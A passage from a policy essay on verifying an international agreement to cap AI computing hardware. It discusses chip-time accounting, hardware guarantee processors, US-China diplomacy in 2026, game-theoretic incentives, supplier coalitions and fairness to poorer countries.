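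A more thorough approach is to make the operator account for nearly all the time that its chips were available. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations uses about 14,700 chip-days, or 4.9%. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 95% of its chips' time to rule out a forbidden run of that size. With 100,000 H100s, it would have to account for more than 99.5%. An agreement with a low ceiling on training runs would need extremely accurate records from the largest data centres, whose operators have the most to hide from competitors.

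Inspectors could test those records by repeating small parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and note which data it used in between. It would immediately give inspectors a short code calculated from each copy, so it could not substitute a different copy later. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random and rerun the training from one copy to the next. If they got nearly the same result, the record for that interval would probably be true. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 100 H100s about a day and a half.

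Choosing where to repeat the training is difficult because the computers would need the developer's code, data and model. Baker and colleagues propose using small clusters of chips that both sides guard, but they list building these clusters as unfinished work. A purely mathematical proof could in principle replace the repeated training without revealing the code, data or model, but Ansari reports that such proofs take far too much computation at this scale.

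Baker and colleagues also suggest attaching devices to existing equipment. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Power meters and similar sensors would give an independent estimate of how much computing took place. Both could be especially useful for chips that are already installed. However, engineers still have to design suitable devices, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not turned them into spying equipment.

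A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but would be inefficient for a large training run, where chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the limit is becoming less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

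An agreement to restrict research would need still more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* suggests reviewing training runs for forbidden methods and searching their data for AI-generated text. Reviewers would then see some of a company's most valuable ideas.

Until better tools exist, governments could compensate by giving inspectors more access. They could station inspectors inside data centres, let them watch the chips through cameras and, as a last resort, switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for declared sites, but they do not examine whether companies and governments would accept it, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

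### Guarantees built into chips

The most ambitious way around the secrecy problem is to make the hardware produce evidence that both sides can trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor.

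All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could record what the chip did. It would sign its records with a secret key. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a training run had used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could verify this statement without learning the exact number or seeing the model. If somebody tried to open an enclosure, the enclosure would erase the key and could also destroy the AI chip.

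The simplest version of the guarantee processor would only report. Another version would enforce rules, perhaps by refusing to continue a training run above a certain size without permission. The processor might need new software about every three months, and would stop the AI chip if it did not receive the update. Either the chip's owner, a single government or a group of governments could control the rules. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public so that rival countries can trust it, with experts from each side taking sample devices apart to check that they match the design.

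A related proposal would spread thousands of small locks across the AI chip, each of which would need regular permission to keep working. Ansari reports that a lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand locks would therefore need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, so space on the chip is evidently not the main obstacle.

Several parts of flexHEG do not exist yet. Engineers would have to develop an enclosure that could withstand tampering by a determined government and still let a hot, fast chip work normally. They would also need a public design for the guarantee processor and reliable methods for combining records from thousands of chips. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor. Nvidia already sells some of the groundwork, in chips that can encrypt a customer's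 work and prove which software they are running. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these features did not yet work for jobs spread over several of Nvidia's chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would allow it.

Estimates of the time required vary with the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that one design could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. For functions built into the chips themselves, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Fitting devices to existing servers would be quicker, but the first devices would probably be less secure. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with modified network cards, locks, seals and cameras,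 and letting companies use them to protect their own models before governments rely on them.

Even a perfect guarantee processor could not distinguish some harmful uses from legitimate ones. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation may be the same whether the goal is to repair the flaws or exploit them. A treaty could use flexHEG to limit the size of training runs or require safety tests, but policing much of the misuse would require other methods.

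If one government controlled the power to stop chips in the enforcing version, it could shut down another country's AI industry in a political dispute. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by requiring several major states to approve each change to the rules, or by leaving out enforcement. A country with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors, so inspectors would have to keep watching the factories.

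## Would the states that matter agree?

The United States and China would probably not agree to limit AI hardware today. Both governments want AI development to continue, and in their only existing agreement on hardware, they promised to restrict each other's supplies less. They have also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Smaller countries could start without them, but would have much less control over chips.

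### Whose consent is needed

An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI chips and the company that designs most of them. Joining would let American officials check how many chips are in China, where they now have to guess how many have been smuggled in. But the United States would have to let foreigners count the chips in its own data centres and give up the power to cut off China's supply at will.

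China would gain a dependable supply of chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Nearly two-fifths of that computing power would therefore depend on trade that Washington is trying to stop. In return for a legal supply, China would have to admit inspectors and probably limit its own chip factories just as they are growing.

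Taiwan's government would worry about its security as well as TSMC's sales. Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield", because other countries have more reason to defend an island whose factories they need. A cap on production would weaken that shield, and so would moving production to places that are easier to inspect. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state.

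South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would lose some sales but gain a formal say in rules that the United States now largely writes. They also have reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Allies can also restrict exports to one another. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour, and did not fully restore normal trade until 2023. South Korea would want a guarantee against such restrictions before it let anyone else control its memory exports.

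The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of money, and want to host huge data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates reportedly reached a preliminary deal to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A global cap on chips would threaten such plans. But the Emirates already depend on American permission. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going there unless the deal involves only approved companies. Fixed international rules might be more predictable than American licensing.

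India makes few advanced chips, so an agreement could work without it for a while, but other developing countries might follow if it refused to join. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because the treaty permanently divides countries into those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and those that had not. Indian diplomats would look for the same division in a treaty on chips.

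### When restraint pays

Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. The table shows one government's score for each outcome, where higher is better. That government's score for racing depends on what it believes about AI.

| This government's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it fears AI whoever is ahead | 3 | 2 |
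| Race, if it mainly wants the lead | 5 | 2 |

A government that fears AI regardless of who leads does best by copying its rival. With outcomes scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), holding back scores 4 and racing 3 if the rival holds back. If the rival races, holding back scores 1 and racing 2. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the average score is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) for holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two such governments could end up racing simply because neither can see what the other is doing, so inspections that raised *p* might be enough to stop them.

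A government that mainly wants the lead does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 5 instead of 4 if the rival stops, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Seeing that the rival has stopped doesn't help, because it only confirms that the lead is available. Inspections can still deter cheating if they catch it early enough for the rival to start racing too, which cuts the cheat's score from 5 to 2. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, it scores 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 4 from complying when *q* is more than one third.

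The required chance of detection rises with the value of the lead. If a government thought a few months' lead would decide everything and scored it at 10, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than three-quarters of the time. They would also have to catch it quickly, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could take just a day and a half to pass the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, before the rival could respond.

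Inspections would be useless if a government preferred a race to mutual restraint. On 14 September 2026 President Trump described the fear that AI will take over as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A president who believed that would have no reason to accept limits, even if inspectors could account for every chip in China. Trump has since spoken of AI's "bad elements", so his view may be less settled than the remark suggests.

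The scores are only illustrative, and real governments are not single decision-makers. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

### Why a freeze favours the leader

The formula for a limit matters as much as the principle of having one, because it determines how large a lead the United States would keep over China. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022, about 72% (14.4 million) went to the United States and 10% (2 million) to China. A freeze would keep the ratio at about seven to one for as long as it lasted. If each country could instead add 3 million a year, after four years the United States would have 26.4 million and China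 14 million, a ratio of less than two to one.

A freeze might still suit China better than no agreement, because Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, so the American lead could otherwise grow. But Chinese officials may compare a freeze with the future they hope for, in which their own factories catch up. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that more American curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

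China also has reason to suspect that a safety limit would be a disguised export control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, but he also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". In an editorial quoted by Mint, it accused Amodei of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

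The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei wants China to stay behind. However, the same editorial argued that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely. China's internet regulator has also warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Chinese officials seem to accept that there is a danger and to object mainly to who would be limited.

Rivals have accepted unequal limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to 315,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships while the United States and Britain kept 525,000 tons each. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The treaty held down battleship building for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, and the limits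 lapsed at the end of 1936. China might accept fewer chips than the United States in exchange for an end to American export controls, but probably not permanently.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and plan to meet again in Miami in December. At the first summit, in Beijing, they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade handles "non-sensitive goods" and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, leaves advanced chips, AI and export controls out of the talks.

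The two governments also competed for other countries' support. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the global South, around its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July. The think tank Brookings titled its briefing for a dialogue later that month *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). When Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments planned official talks on AI, Chinese commentators suggested that the Americans wanted the talks because they feared losing the AI race.

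In September, two days after Amodei's appeal, China's foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xi's visit to Washington later that month still produced the year's most concrete result. The White House said the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would establish a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups for helping to stop disputes from escalating.

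The two governments may have little information to exchange through the channel at first. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more authority over its companies, but several agencies share it, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to models. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

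On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose limits on hardware. A week later, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published the new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

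Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle" AI. Reports differ on the words just before that. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "any form of robust regulation". The first wording would single out international rules and the second would cover strict rules of any kind, but either would include an agency with power over chips.

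The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said afterwards the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told reporters not to "harbor excessive illusions" about what summits could change.

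The Miami meeting will take place around the G20 summit of 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported that the United States had already stripped down the G20's agenda by July, so the summit is unlikely to produce a wider agreement on AI.

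Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). A formula that let China catch up in computing power would be hard to reconcile with that second aim.

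### China's means of retaliation

The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* reports that the 2025 trade truce between the United States and China included an understanding that Washington would hold off new technology curbs in exchange for a steady flow of Chinese minerals. Each side now says the other is not keeping it. American officials complain that rare earths are arriving too slowly, and China's Commerce Ministry says the November chip rule violates what the presidents agreed.

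China's threats are credible because it dominates the supply of several materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to American chip controls, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, and that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains. A pause on further rare earth controls ends on 10 January.

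Six days after extending the suspension, China announced new controls on robots. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots and for related joints and software. The robots covered include ones that can move at 20 kilometres an hour and work in extreme temperatures. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that shares in Unitree, which earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, fell 8%. China cited the robots' military uses, much as the US does with chips.

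Both governments have reasons to keep the truce for now. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Trump has publicly supported Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of chip sales to China. But the new US Congress takes office in January, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls. The truce also comes up for renewal every few months, while a hardware agreement would need to last for many years.

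### A club of suppliers

If the United States and China cannot agree, the countries that supply AI hardware could together set conditions on its sale. The American-led Pax Silica is the nearest thing to such a group. On 15 November the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed its San Francisco Declaration. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework for protecting sensitive technology and securing supply chains.

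These ten countries design most AI chips and make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. But the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, have not signed. The declaration also aims to secure the members' own supply and does not limit how much hardware they may have, so it is far from a safety agreement.

Membership has not brought equal treatment either. The American chip rule took effect four days after the signing and added licence requirements for sales to Singapore and the Emirates. Factories now also need a licence to ship advanced chips for Israeli designers, unless Washington had already approved those designers. Countries will find it hard to rely on a group whose leader can change the terms alone.

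A supplier club could still be useful as a first step. Its members could agree on serial numbers, sales records and checks on data centres, and China could join later. But Beijing might see a finished system designed by its rivals and speed up work on its own chips. If the club wanted China to join, it would have to publish terms that allowed it to.

### Pressure from smaller powers

LaForge and Orr's plan relies on customers instead of suppliers. According to PYMNTS, countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa could require safety tests before admitting AI products, pool money for testing centres, share incident reports and draw up "red lines" for AI development before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

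These countries could begin without permission from Washington or Beijing, and companies would have a commercial reason to comply. But the countries depend on the United States for chips. India, Japan and South Korea have just signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Brazil now faces extra licence requirements. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A government that barred an American model could therefore lose access to chips.

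If Washington punished members, South Korea could threaten to withhold memory and the Netherlands lithography machines, but South Africa has no such leverage. The plan would work much better if the countries that supply hardware promised to support members that Washington punished, but they would risk their alliances with the United States.

### Starting with two countries

The United States and China could also begin with small agreements and add to them. American and Chinese experts already discuss AI's dangers in unofficial "Track Two" talks at think tanks and universities (Ruwitch, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*). There they can work out technical details before officials have to commit themselves.

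The Cold War is an encouraging example. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and less than seven weeks later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on inspections. Washington and Moscow could each detect most other tests from outside the other's territory.

A first agreement on AI hardware could likewise cover only what each side can already see. Satellites can find the largest data centres, so the two governments might exchange lists of them and compare the lists with their own intelligence. This would show whether the lists were honest and, if they were, raise each side's estimate of *p*, without limiting anyone's computing power.

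### Waiting for a disaster

Some people expect governments to agree only after a serious accident. The Chernobyl disaster sped up agreement on warnings much more than agreement on controls. Governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986. They didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on national reports and criticism from other members, without compulsory inspections.

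An AI disaster might also push the two countries apart. Chernobyl's radiation could be traced to its source, but if nobody could trace a cyberattack by an AI system, each government might blame the other. A government that decided the attack showed AI's value as a weapon would want more chips. If the disaster were bad enough, there might be nobody left to negotiate. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan, but a register set up beforehand would let governments act much faster if one happened.

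### Sovereignty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants in the United States, China and nearly every other country. This precedent suggests that critics are too pessimistic about routine visits when they object that no great power would let foreigners inspect the machines behind its economy and armed forces.

The same convention also supports the critics. American law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a "challenge" inspection, the kind meant for suspected cheating. A chip agency could probably get permission to count hardware at declared commercial sites, but it would have much more trouble visiting a military data centre that a government denied having.

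### Concentrated power

A government that controlled a body able to stop chip deliveries or switch off data centres could use it against competitors or critics. Dividing authority would reduce this risk, because an agency that only counted chips could do far less harm than one that also approved sales. Published rules would make favouritism easier to spot.

Supporters can also reply that power over chips is already concentrated. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and one American bureau decides which foreigners may buy the best chips. That process is also open to private influence. Khaleej Times reports that while Washington was drafting conditions for chip sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, Nvidia passed on those companies' edits. The Commerce Department says it has long consulted licence applicants in this way. An international body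 would attract lobbyists too, but China and other members would at least see the draft conditions.

### Poorer countries' access to compute

A freeze would be hardest to justify to countries with almost no AI chips. The United States and China have received about 82% of the computing power sold since 2022, and all other countries, including those in Europe and the Gulf as well as Japan, share the rest. Many African and Asian governments would see a freeze as a way to keep them customers permanently. China could use that resentment to win support for its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

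An agreement could exempt small data centres, as Trager and colleagues' 1,000-chip threshold would, and reserve some new chips for poorer countries. If it allowed 5 million new H100-equivalents a year and reserved a tenth of them, the reserve would be 500,000 a year, ten times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India over three years.

A country with chips reserved for it would still have to pay for them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 500,000 would cost more than $15 billion, not counting data centres and power stations. Foreign companies would be willing to pay, but they might then use the chips themselves, as ByteDance planned to do in Malaysia. The agreement would therefore have to reserve computing time for local users as well as chips for local data centres, and inspectors would have to check who the users were.
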